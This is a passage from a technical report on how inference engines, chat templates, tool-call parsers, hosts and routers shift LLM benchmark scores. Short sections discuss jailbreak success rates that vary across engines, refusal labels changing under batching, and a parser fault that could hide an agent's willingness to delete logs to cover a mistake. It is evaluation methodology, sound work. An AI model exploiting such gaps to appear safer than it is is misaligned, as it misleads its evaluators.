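*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that raising the temperature doesn't remove the problem, since rounding changes the probabilities from which the engine draws. Averaging many runs reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7, the 7B model's average score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.4 points, slightly below the 0.7 they measured in FP32.

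### The price of repeatable output

One remedy is to compute in FP32, which Yuan and colleagues say takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Another remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines a batch-invariant kernel as one that gives a request the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. The kernel has to divide every sum the same way, even when another division would be faster. For example, when an ordinary attention kernel reads 1,000 stored tokens, it might split them into four pieces of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into a different number of pieces when the server's load changes. The version from Thinking Machines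 Lab fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so it always splits the 1,000 into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Batch-invariant inference is slower. Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improving the attention kernel. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation now describes an optional setting for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. Operators of shared servers have a reason to leave it off, because in one test in *LLM-42* (2026) a single request that needed determinism slowed the whole batch and cut the server's throughput by 56%.

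Deterministic inference may be getting faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their method, which fixes only the few batch-dependent values that decide which kernel runs, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant and reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%. Both sets of figures come from the methods' own developers. Batch invariance doesn't make answers match across different GPUs or software versions, and customers can't switch it on when they use somebody else's endpoint.

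### Five engines and a reference

Yuan and colleagues kept the engine fixed and changed the hardware. In the most thorough comparison of engines so far, Pape and colleagues ran vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama on the same H100 GPU, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. All the engines used FP16, greedy decoding, a batch size of one and the same output limits, and the team applied the chat template itself. The team ran each combination of engine, model and benchmark with twelve random seeds.

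The benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The table shows the difference in points between the highest and lowest of the six scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
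| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The distilled 7B model had the largest spread on GSM8K, scoring 78.47% with the reference and 61.87% with Ollama. The two gave different answers to 27.37% of the questions, or about 361 of 1,319. Chance can't explain a net loss of 219 correct answers. Even if all 361 changes had affected correctness, with each equally likely to help or hurt, the standard deviation of the net change would be only √361 = 19 answers.

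Most engines scored exactly the same with all twelve seeds, which is what greedy decoding without batching should produce. Their zero standard deviations mean that the scores are repeatable on these questions, but a small lead over another engine might not hold on new ones.

### Defaults behind the largest gaps

Pape and colleagues then changed one feature at a time on GSM8K and GPQA. The biggest gains came from correcting Ollama's extra start token and its repetition penalty. LMDeploy also added a start token for the distilled DeepSeek model.

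| Correction | Model | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama: remove the start token | Llama 3.1 8B | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Ollama: remove the start token | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| Ollama: set the penalty to 1.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| Ollama: set the penalty to 1.0 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | +11.67 | +1.52 |
| LMDeploy: remove the start token | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | +4.70 | 0 |

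Qwen3 4B's template has no start token, so that fault could not affect it, and changing the penalty left its scores the same. The penalty probably lowers the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score because a written solution has to keep repeating numbers from the question. The two Ollama corrections for the DeepSeek model, tested separately, add up to 19.02 points. That is more than the whole gap, so their effects probably overlap.

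These defaults account for nearly all of the headline figure of 16.6 points. With LMDeploy's start token removed, the reference and the four engines other than Ollama all score between 78.24% and 78.47% on GSM8K with the DeepSeek model, a difference of three questions. The headline figure is therefore a good estimate of how much an unnoticed default can lower a score, but not of the effect of different arithmetic.

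The team's further checks support the same reading. On L40 GPUs the spread was 17.2 points, with Ollama again scoring lowest, and at a temperature of 0.7 the spread was nearly unchanged. In tests with batches of four, which excluded Ollama and llama.cpp, Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by at most 0.22 points.

### Drift without a direction

After correcting for defaults, Pape and colleagues still saw scores change when they switched off individual optimizations. Most of these changes are small given the size of the benchmark. GPQA has 198 questions, so each is worth 0.51 points. Suppose one engine is right and the other wrong on 30 of them. If chance decided which engine got each one right, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 questions. A gap of ten questions, or 5 points, would not be surprising.

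Switching off prefix caching changed GPQA scores by two questions or fewer in 11 of 12 combinations of engine and model. The exception was the distilled DeepSeek model on Ollama, which gained seven questions on GPQA but lost about half a point on GSM8K. Across all 12 combinations, five GPQA scores fell, six rose and one stayed the same. Engines can also record a series of GPU operations and replay them as one unit, called a CUDA graph. Switching this off moved GPQA scores by up to three questions in either direction.

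Exact ties are another source of drift. FP16 has so few digits that two tokens can end up with identical logits. The reference picks the token with the lower ID, but LMDeploy's parallel selection step picks one depending on thread timing. This step comes after the model has computed its logits, so it doesn't contradict Thinking Machines Lab's account. Making LMDeploy follow the reference's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by seven questions and Qwen3 4B's by one, and didn't change Llama 3.1 8B's.

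The DeepSeek model's GPQA scores on LMDeploy and Ollama differed by 17 questions, or 8.59 points. That gap looks too large for chance if the two engines disagreed on only about 30 questions, but it is the widest among fifteen possible pairs of engines. The tie-breaking rule accounts for seven of the 17 questions, and Ollama's start token and penalty, corrected one at a time, account for four and three more, respectively. Llama gained nine GPQA questions when Ollama's start token was removed. That gain would be doubtful by itself, but it is credible because the same correction recovered 110 questions on GSM8K.

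Pape and colleagues also warn that the choice of engine can reverse the ranking of two models, which happened in one of 20 comparisons. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat the distilled DeepSeek model by 71 questions to 66 with the reference but lost by 70 to 71 with LMDeploy. Both leads are too small to rank the models. No engine was best in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the reference had the sole highest score in only 7.

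### Jailbreaks and refusals

On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on the distilled DeepSeek model was 51.8% on vLLM and varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted almost every attack on every engine. If the team used the benchmark's standard 100 requests, 8.9 points is about nine requests, which is enough to matter when comparing two models' safety. The cause is unknown because the team investigated causes only on GSM8K and GPQA. It could be a default such as the repetition penalty, which would make the difference easy to correct.

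Batching seems to have a much smaller effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answers from three small models under different batch conditions at temperature zero. Under automatic scoring, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and labels on ordinary questions in 0.14%. But a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were still refusals, worded differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. In a larger test with 15 models, safety labels were no more likely to change than other labels, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81.

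Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which a label had changed. The label changed again in 22 of them with ordinary vLLM and in none with vLLM's batch-invariant setting.

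## Chat templates and tool-call parsing

Pape and colleagues applied the chat template themselves when they compared engines, but the server normally does this and also parses the model's output. A fault in either step can make a model seem unable or unwilling to use tools.

### One request as the model reads it

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a prompt format called Harmony. An example request in OpenAI's guide to the format, simplified here to a single tool, contains an instruction to use a friendly tone, a question about the weather in San Francisco, and a description of a function named get_current_weather that needs a location. The chat template turns these into one sequence with four parts.

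| Part | What the template writes |
|---|---|
| System | A start marker and the word "system"; a sentence identifying the model as ChatGPT; its knowledge cutoff, the current date and the level of reasoning effort; the channels it may write in; an end marker |
| Developer | A start marker and the word "developer"; the instruction about tone; the description of the function; an end marker |
| User | A start marker and the word "user"; the question; an end marker |
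| Assistant | A start marker and the word "assistant", with nothing after it |

The researcher's program describes the function in JSON, but the template rewrites the description in a notation like that of the programming language TypeScript:

`type get_current_weather = (_: { location: string }) => any;`

OpenAI advises hosts to follow this notation closely because it affects how accurately the model calls functions. Harmony puts the text that most APIs call the "system prompt" in the developer part, but gpt-oss gives the system part priority when instructions conflict. A host that copied a researcher's system prompt into the system part would therefore give it higher priority than the format specifies.

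The system part also contains the current date, so an identical request produces a different prompt the next day. *Dating the Model* found that the date can affect scores.

### Faults that the request does not show

A researcher who logs only her request can't see what the template did to it. If the template has no rule for the system role, it may leave out her system instructions even though they appear in her log. Her log also won't show whether the template omitted the assistant marker or used another model's markers. Wrong markers can sharply reduce performance, according to Hugging Face.

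Some experiments, including Kaya's, supply the first words of a reply. Hugging Face explains that on a reasoning model, prefilling the answer this way closes the reasoning section before the model has written anything in it. A researcher testing how the model responds to a compliant opening may not realize that she has also switched off its reasoning. She can prefill the reasoning field instead, which leaves the section open, but the model then continues her reasoning rather than her answer.

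### Keeping and dropping earlier reasoning

In a conversation with several turns, the template also determines how much of the model's earlier reasoning the prompt includes. Harmony separates an assistant's output into three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most function calls, and "final" for the answer to the user. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that once the model has written a final answer, later prompts should leave out the reasoning that led to it. If the model's last message was a tool call, the next prompt should include the reasoning since the previous final answer.

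The rule exists because gpt-oss can call a tool partway through its reasoning. Suppose it plans five searches and makes the first. If the next prompt contains the search result but not the plan, the model has to work out again what it was doing.

To keep the reasoning, the host must return it and the researcher's program must send it back. Chat Completions, the most common programming interface, has no agreed field for the reasoning. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* notes that some hosts call the field "reasoning" and others "reasoning_content". A program that looks for only one name may lose the reasoning from a host that uses the other, without an error message. OpenAI calls the returned reasoning crucial for tool calling, but neither guide reports how much performance drops without it.

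Misplaced reasoning can also distort a safety experiment. OpenAI did not train the analysis channel, which holds the model's reasoning, to the same safety standards as the final answer, and tells developers not to show that channel to users. If a host's software mixes the two channels, a researcher may score reasoning as a harmful answer.

### A format that its own documents got wrong

Hosts had to implement Harmony's roles, channels and rules for earlier reasoning when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. That month, users compared the chat template published with gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face with OpenAI's guide and found several differences:

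- The model can write a short notice to the user before calling a tool, but the template treated any such text as private reasoning.
- The template kept old reasoning before tool calls even after the model had given its final answer.
- When it wrote out earlier tool calls, it left out a marker that the model itself places before the word "json".
- A settings file omitted the marker that ends a tool call from the list of tokens that stop generation, so the model kept writing when it should have waited for the tool's result.

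A Hugging Face maintainer replied that he had generally followed the output of OpenAI's software library instead of the guide, because much of the format was still changing during development. Another user complained that the template closed earlier answers with the ordinary end marker, while the guide required a different one. An OpenAI employee answered that the template was right and the guide was wrong. A host that followed the guide exactly would therefore have closed earlier answers with the wrong marker.

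Fireworks AI, one of the hosts, says it found and fixed another bug, in the code that converts the text into tokens. Such faults may help explain why gpt-oss scored differently on different hosts. OpenAI has since published a script for testing a host's tool calls. To pass, the host must have no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures: the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, and the share in which every attempt succeeds. OpenAI describes this as a quick check for major faults and says it does not guarantee accuracy.

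### From raw text to a structured call

In the weather example, gpt-oss first writes a line of reasoning in the analysis channel. It then opens a message in the commentary channel, addresses it to functions.get_current_weather, labels the contents as JSON and writes {"location":"San Francisco"}. The message ends with a marker that makes the engine stop.

The parser puts the function's name and arguments into separate fields of the response. The researcher's program uses another field, the finish reason, to decide what to do next. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, describes the usual arrangement in *use kimi api to complete tool calls*. When the model calls a function, the finish reason is "tool_calls", the field for ordinary text is empty, and a list contains each call's identifier, function name and arguments. The program runs the function and sends back the result.

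If the parser doesn't recognise the call, the server may return it as ordinary text with the finish reason "stop". Many agent programs treat this text as the model's final answer and end the run. The forum post *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* reports this failure with the model hosted on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Questions that needed a couple of tool calls worked, but when a question needed about five or more, the model's raw Harmony text sometimes came back as the answer and ended the run, even though the software had parsed the earlier calls correctly. *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026) describes voice agents that read the call aloud.

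An experiment that counts actions will record each of these cases as a model that chose not to act. If the experiment tests whether an agent will delete a log file to hide a mistake, a broken parser will make the agent look safer than it is.

An operator can easily choose the wrong parser because each family of models has its own notation for tool calls. NVIDIA's *tool call parsing dynamo* lists a parser for MiniMax M2, which writes calls in XML, and separate parsers for DeepSeek V3 and V4, which use different markers. The V4 parser also has different names in vLLM and SGLang. In vLLM's example for Llama 3.1 8B, the operator also selects a chat template written for tool calling, so the template may differ from the one that came with the model.

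### Requests that never reached the model

Some servers reject a request that includes tools before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, wanted to know how often small models write a valid tool call. They ran nine models through Ollama, eight times each, on a task that required several calls.

Ollama uses a fixed entry in each model's template to determine whether the model supports tools. It rejected every request that included tools for Phi-3 and two Gemma 3 models, so these three models never ran. The agent program retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. Counting the tool calls in the saved conversations would have given a rate of 0% for all three models.

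The refusals came from Ollama's rules. llama.cpp ran the same weight files and accepted the same request for Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model. Tang and Zheng tried Phi-3 and the smallest Qwen model on the other engines. SGLang accepted both but returned their calls as text. vLLM refused both until the operator switched on tool calling and chose a parser, and even then it returned no structured call from either model. Qwen had written its call inside a code block, where the parser didn't find it, and Phi-3 had written ordinary prose.

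Tang and Zheng also varied whether they sent the tool definitions in the request's tools field, as written instructions in the prompt, or both ways. The table shows the percentage of turns with a valid call, averaged over the eight runs. It excludes turns in which the model gave no response.

| Model | Tools field only | Both | Written instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0 | 35 | 34 |
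| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38 | 58 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23 | 82 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59 | 89 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60 | 80 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 82 | 44 |
| Phi-3 mini | Refused | Not run | 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Refused | Not run | 100 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Refused | Not run | 38 |

Adding written instructions to the tools field helped every model that Ollama accepted, so the low scores in the first column do not mean the models could not call tools. Llama did much worse with written instructions alone. Tang and Zheng attribute this drop to the written format bypassing Llama's built-in support for tool calls. But the drop may depend on the task, because Llama submitted a valid call on all six programming problems that needed only one call.

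The percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Phi-3's 38% runs from 12% to 75%, and Gemma 3 4B's perfect score excludes the half of its turns in which it did not respond. The scores also depend on the averaging method. With written instructions, the smallest Qwen model scored 34% when each run counted equally but 85% when each turn did, because one run contained 41 turns of repeated valid calls. Tang and Zheng therefore decline to rank the models. The refusals are much firmer evidence because Ollama rejected the three models every time, though versions after the one tested, 0.30.8, may accept them.

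Forcing the output into the right format solves only part of the problem. Under constrained decoding, the engine allows only tokens that fit a given format, here a call to one of the listed tools. With this constraint, all nine models wrote a valid call in eight out of eight single-step trials. In full runs, however, the weaker models could not stop, because every turn had to be another tool call. The smallest Qwen model reached 869 turns in one run before Tang and Zheng cut it off.

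### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

Larger models have similar problems. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 with a Moonshot test of 4,000 requests. The model made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own API, where every call was valid.

To find the cause, the developer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to an interface that accepts raw text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template function accepted the option that adds this marker but didn't list it as a named parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passes only named parameters, so it dropped the option without a warning. Moonshot's team added the option to the function's parameter list, and the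 developer submitted a change to make vLLM pass such standard options even when they aren't listed.

The second bug affected conversations in which an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt with its brackets and quotation marks. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both plain text and lists.

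The third bug was in the parser. Kimi's format gives each call an identifier such as functions.search:2. If earlier messages came from another system and had identifiers such as search:0, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote search:2. The parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, found none and discarded the whole call, even though the identifier still contained the name. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming all the earlier identifiers before the model receives them. The developer recommended that other hosts do the same and proposed a more tolerant parser. Fixing the first two bugs had already made the wrong identifiers less common.

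| | Moonshot's API | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Share valid | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The final column uses the figures in the post's results table. The text below that table gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls, without explaining the difference. By either count, valid calls rose more than fourfold. The post gives counts only before and after all the fixes, so the contribution of each fix is unknown, although the raw-text experiment suggests that the missing marker had the largest effect.

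The share of valid calls fell because the repaired prompts produced many more calls, some to tools that were not in the current request. For example, the model might call an image generator that appeared only in the earlier conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with its Enforcer component, which uses constrained decoding to limit calls to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, which explains part of the remaining gap between vLLM and Moonshot.

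### Moonshot's test for other hosts

The 4,000 requests come from the K2 Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that the company built the tool because Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the published half of the test for the reasoning model K2 Thinking. This half has 2,000 conversations with tool definitions, ranging from 155 to more than 36,000 characters, and records how Moonshot's API responded to each. The verifier sends each conversation to the host being tested, which writes only the next message. In one sample, a user has a long conversation about images while a search tool is available. Moonshot's API replied without searching, so a host matches if it also replies without a tool call.

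The first measure, trigger similarity, is the F1 score of these decisions. Suppose the host and Moonshot's API both call a tool in 510 conversations, only the host does in 475, only Moonshot's API does in 173, and neither does in 842. Precision is the share of the host's calls that match a call by Moonshot's API, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also makes.

precision = 510 / (510 + 475) ≈ 0.52

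recall = 510 / (510 + 173) ≈ 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.61

This host would miss the rough pass mark of 0.73 for K2 Thinking, mainly because it calls tools too often. The pass mark is well below 1 partly because Moonshot runs the test at a temperature of 1, so even the same endpoint can produce different outputs on a second attempt. On vLLM, the repaired K2 reached an F1 of 0.84.

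The second measure, schema accuracy, is the percentage of the host's calls that fit the declared format. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* listed 1,958 calls by K2 Thinking on Moonshot's own API and 1,703 on Fireworks, all of them valid. Fireworks therefore scored 100%, although the model made 13% fewer calls there. Neither measure compares the contents of the calls, so a host can do well on both while the model searches for the wrong thing.

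A match also doesn't mean that calling the tool was right, since the standard is whatever Moonshot's API did. If that API searched unnecessarily, a host that answered directly would lose points. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests and benefits when its API sets the standard. A host could also run the released weights correctly and still score poorly because it lacks the Enforcer or doesn't rename identifiers. A low score is therefore good evidence that an endpoint differs from Moonshot's, but weaker evidence that its weights differ.

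In 2026, Moonshot released a broader, six-part Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and checks that programs send earlier reasoning back correctly.

| Check | What it tests |
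|---|---|
| Preliminary check | Whether the host enforces the required settings; it must pass before the other tests begin |
| OCRBench | Image input, in a five-minute test |
| MMMU Pro | How the host prepares varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which can expose faults in the attention cache and damage from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | Trigger similarity and schema accuracy |
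| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks carried out by an agent |

Moonshot has not released its SWE-Bench test because it needs a separate isolated environment for running code. For three of the other benchmarks, Moonshot publishes its own API's scores as a reference, such as an average of 98.4% over 32 attempts on AIME 2025. Running the full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release, and it plans to publish the hosts' results on a leaderboard.

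## Third-party hosts and request routers

A third-party host is a provider other than the model's developer. Each host builds its own serving stack, which is why Moonshot tests other companies' hosting of Kimi. Popular models have many third-party hosts. At the end of 2025, Li and colleagues counted 29 providers on AI Ping, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. A researcher who uses a router may receive answers from several hosts in one experiment without choosing any of them.

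### What can change behind the same name

A host can keep a model's name in the catalogue the same while quantizing the model, running an old version of the engine, setting a low output limit or shortening the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

When a conversation outgrows a host's context window, the host has to reject the request or cut some of the text. In a study of long conversations, a host with a shorter window might therefore drop early instructions that another host keeps. A shorter window makes no difference to short prompts. Li and colleagues found that context windows varied between hosts but did not publish the exact sizes.

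Hosts also differ in the settings they accept. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a host may receive a request with a setting it doesn't support, and will ignore that setting. If a researcher sets a random seed, one host may apply it and another may not, and both will return a normal answer. For a few settings, including tools and a required response format, OpenRouter prefers hosts that support them. OpenRouter also deletes the "strict" option from tool definitions for Claude unless the request includes a particular header.

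The request format, or protocol, also limits the choice of host. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that, on average, 12.2 supported each model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, but only 3.6 did through an Anthropic-compatible one. This matters to researchers who run open-weight models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did with four models.

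The API protocol may also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own API format and Chat Completions. Part of the gap may be because Chat Completions has no agreed field for earlier reasoning.

A host's name doesn't always identify a single endpoint. DeepInfra offers Google's Gemma 4 31B through an FP8 endpoint and a separate "turbo" endpoint, and Google's cloud has endpoints in several regions. If a request to OpenRouter names only the host, the router may use any of that host's standard endpoints for the model.

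### How a router chooses a host

By default, OpenRouter compares hosts on recent measurements of their traffic:

- the price customers actually pay, after discounts for cached text
- the speed of generation
- the delay before the first token
- how often the host turns requests away because it is full
- how often requests fail because of the host
- whether tool calls come back well formed

OpenRouter picks a host at random for each request, with the odds weighted so that the best-performing hosts get most of the traffic. Weaker hosts still get a few requests so that OpenRouter can detect whether they improve. The weights change within minutes when a host slows down or starts to fail. Later messages in a conversation go to the same host while it has the earlier text in its cache.

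The rule itself also changes. In June 2026, OpenRouter still described a default that chose among stable, cheap hosts and weighted them by the inverse square of their price. In its example, host A charges $1 per million tokens and host C charges $3, so

share of A = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/3²) = 0.90

and C gets the other 10%. Host B charges $2 but has had recent outages, so the router tries it last. If B became stable again, the same formula would give A 73%, B 18% and C 8%. A researcher who ran the same code before and after B's recovery would have used a different mix of hosts.

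Failures also change the mix of hosts, because OpenRouter sends each failed request to a replacement drawn from the remaining hosts. Finn, in *Weighted random fallback flattens to uniform under high error rates*, points out that this kind of fallback pushes the shares towards equality when hosts fail often. If A and C start with 90% and 10% of the traffic and each fails on half of its requests, A supplies only 63% of the answers, because C answers many of the requests that A failed to answer.

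The request can also affect which host OpenRouter chooses. If the request sets an output limit, OpenRouter considers only hosts that allow answers of that length. If it includes tools, OpenRouter tries to find hosts that support them. An experiment that compares a model with and without tools may therefore also change the host, even if it sends the two kinds of request in random order.

### gpt-oss-120b on eleven hosts

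The best-known comparison of hosts dates from August 2025, just after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran the AIME 2025 mathematics problems 32 times on each host, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores from the first results and from an update on 20 August.

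| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

With 30 problems, a score of 93.3% means 28 correct answers and 80% means 24. CompactifAI's very low score is weak evidence about ordinary hosting, because the company sells heavily compressed versions of models. Excluding that score, the first results ranged over 13.3 points.

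Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM. A Microsoft engineer confirmed that this version ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure matched the best hosts. Epoch AI later found a similar fault when it reached Amazon's service through OpenRouter. The setting did not arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

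Clark (2025) reports in *Provider Variance*, a post for OpenRouter, that most hosts had similar scores for gpt-oss-120b by September 2025. The range was equally narrow in Clark's results for DeepSeek 3.1, which had been out for longer, even though DeepInfra ran it at FP4. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. The August results are therefore a poor guide to mature endpoints but relevant to anyone who tests a model in the weeks after its release.

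Hosts with similar benchmark scores can still answer other questions differently. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to judge evidence and ran it through two serving routes, with identical prompts and greedy decoding. The verdicts agreed in 217 of 279 cases, or 78%. The paper studies one error in particular, which is giving a one-sided verdict when the evidence conflicts. The model made this error in 48.3% of the cases with conflicting evidence on one route and 38.8% on the other.

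The two routes probably differed systematically, at least on this task. The paper does not claim that these two rates differ, because their confidence intervals overlap, but both routes judged the same cases, so the direction of the changes is more informative. In 28 cases a one-sided verdict on the first route became "conflicting" on the second, and in only 5 did the reverse happen. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √33, or about 6, so a difference of 23 is very unlikely to be chance.

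### When an error becomes a wrong answer

Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, four times per host, to see how hosts affect benchmark scores, using free credits from OpenRouter. Scores varied between hosts for every model, but much more for some models than others.

Part of this variation came from requests that never produced a proper answer. Several hosts were too busy and rejected requests, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter. Others returned empty or incomplete answers well below the output limit. Some requests ran past the ten-minute limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Epoch AI left out hosts whose output limits were too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some answers.

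When a host failed to respond to a question, Epoch AI retried the question up to three times and marked it wrong if every retry failed. A host that never responds to 10% of questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly would therefore score 72%. This score measures the service fairly but underestimates the model, and Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a model's score.

Leaving out failed questions can also bias a score. A busy host may reject easy and hard questions equally, but time limits and cut-offs mostly affect long answers, which models tend to write for harder questions. The remaining questions would then be easier on average than the full set. Hosts differ in how often this could happen. Li and colleagues found that slow responses made up less than 0.3% of the traffic at some providers and nearly 5% at others, although they did not say how long a delay counted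 as slow.

### One hundred labels for each sentence

Social scientists often use language models to classify text, and methodologists advise them to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero so that others can reproduce the labels. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested whether this advice works through OpenRouter. They had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, on 33 hosts. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, bringing the total to about one million classifications.

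When open-weight models ran through OpenRouter, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label in every repetition, depending on the model. On the team's own hardware at temperature zero, all sentences did.

A sentence fails this test if even one of its 100 labels differs, so the lowest figure may make the labels look less stable than they are. If every label had an independent 1.3% chance of differing from the usual one, only about 27% of sentences would get the same label 100 times (0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27). In practice, the changes probably cluster in ambiguous sentences. The percentages show that a researcher can't expect to reproduce a complete set of labels, but they don't measure how far the average ideology of a manifesto would move. Labels that are identical on the team's own hardware also aren't necessarily correct.

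Higton and colleagues also asked how much of the variation came from differences between hosts. Let Y be the label, coded as 1 for "left" and 0 for anything else, and let P be the host. The total variance then has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | P)] + Var(E[Y | P])

The first term, the within-provider variance, is the average amount by which labels vary when the same host classifies the same sentence repeatedly. The second, the between-provider variance, measures how far apart the hosts' average labels are.

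Suppose two hosts each handle half the requests to classify a sentence. If one always chooses "left" and the other never does, the within-provider variance is 0 and the between-provider variance is 0.25. If one chooses "left" 95% of the time and the other 85%, the within-provider variance is 0.0875 and the between-provider variance is only 0.0025. In the second case, using only one host would, on average, leave almost all the variation.

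For five of the eight models, most of the variance was within providers, so pinning a host would have removed less than half of it on average. Changes in batch size or hardware may be responsible, since Yuan and colleagues showed that both can alter answers under greedy decoding. A host may also spread requests over several endpoints or update its software during a study.

Sending more requests makes an average more precise when answers vary randomly from one request to the next, but it doesn't correct for an update halfway through a study, which shifts all the later answers.

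### Why a larger sample does not help

Even if two runs use the same hosts, a change in the share of requests each host receives can create a false effect. For example, a researcher might test a new instruction that has no effect on the model, using a router that splits requests between host A, which scores 65% on the test, and host B, which scores 55%. If the router sends 90% of requests to A in the baseline run but only 15% in the run with the new instruction, the expected score falls from 64% to 56.5%.

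baseline: 0.90 × 65 + 0.10 × 55 = 64.0

new instruction: 0.15 × 65 + 0.85 × 55 = 56.5

The researcher sees a loss of 7.5 points. This false effect equals the change in A's share multiplied by the difference between the hosts, here 0.75 × 10. It does not depend on the number of questions, so a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer, as the table shows for independent answers.

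| Answers in each run | Average apparent loss | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 points | −6.0 to 21.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 3.2 to 11.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 points | 6.1 to 8.9 |

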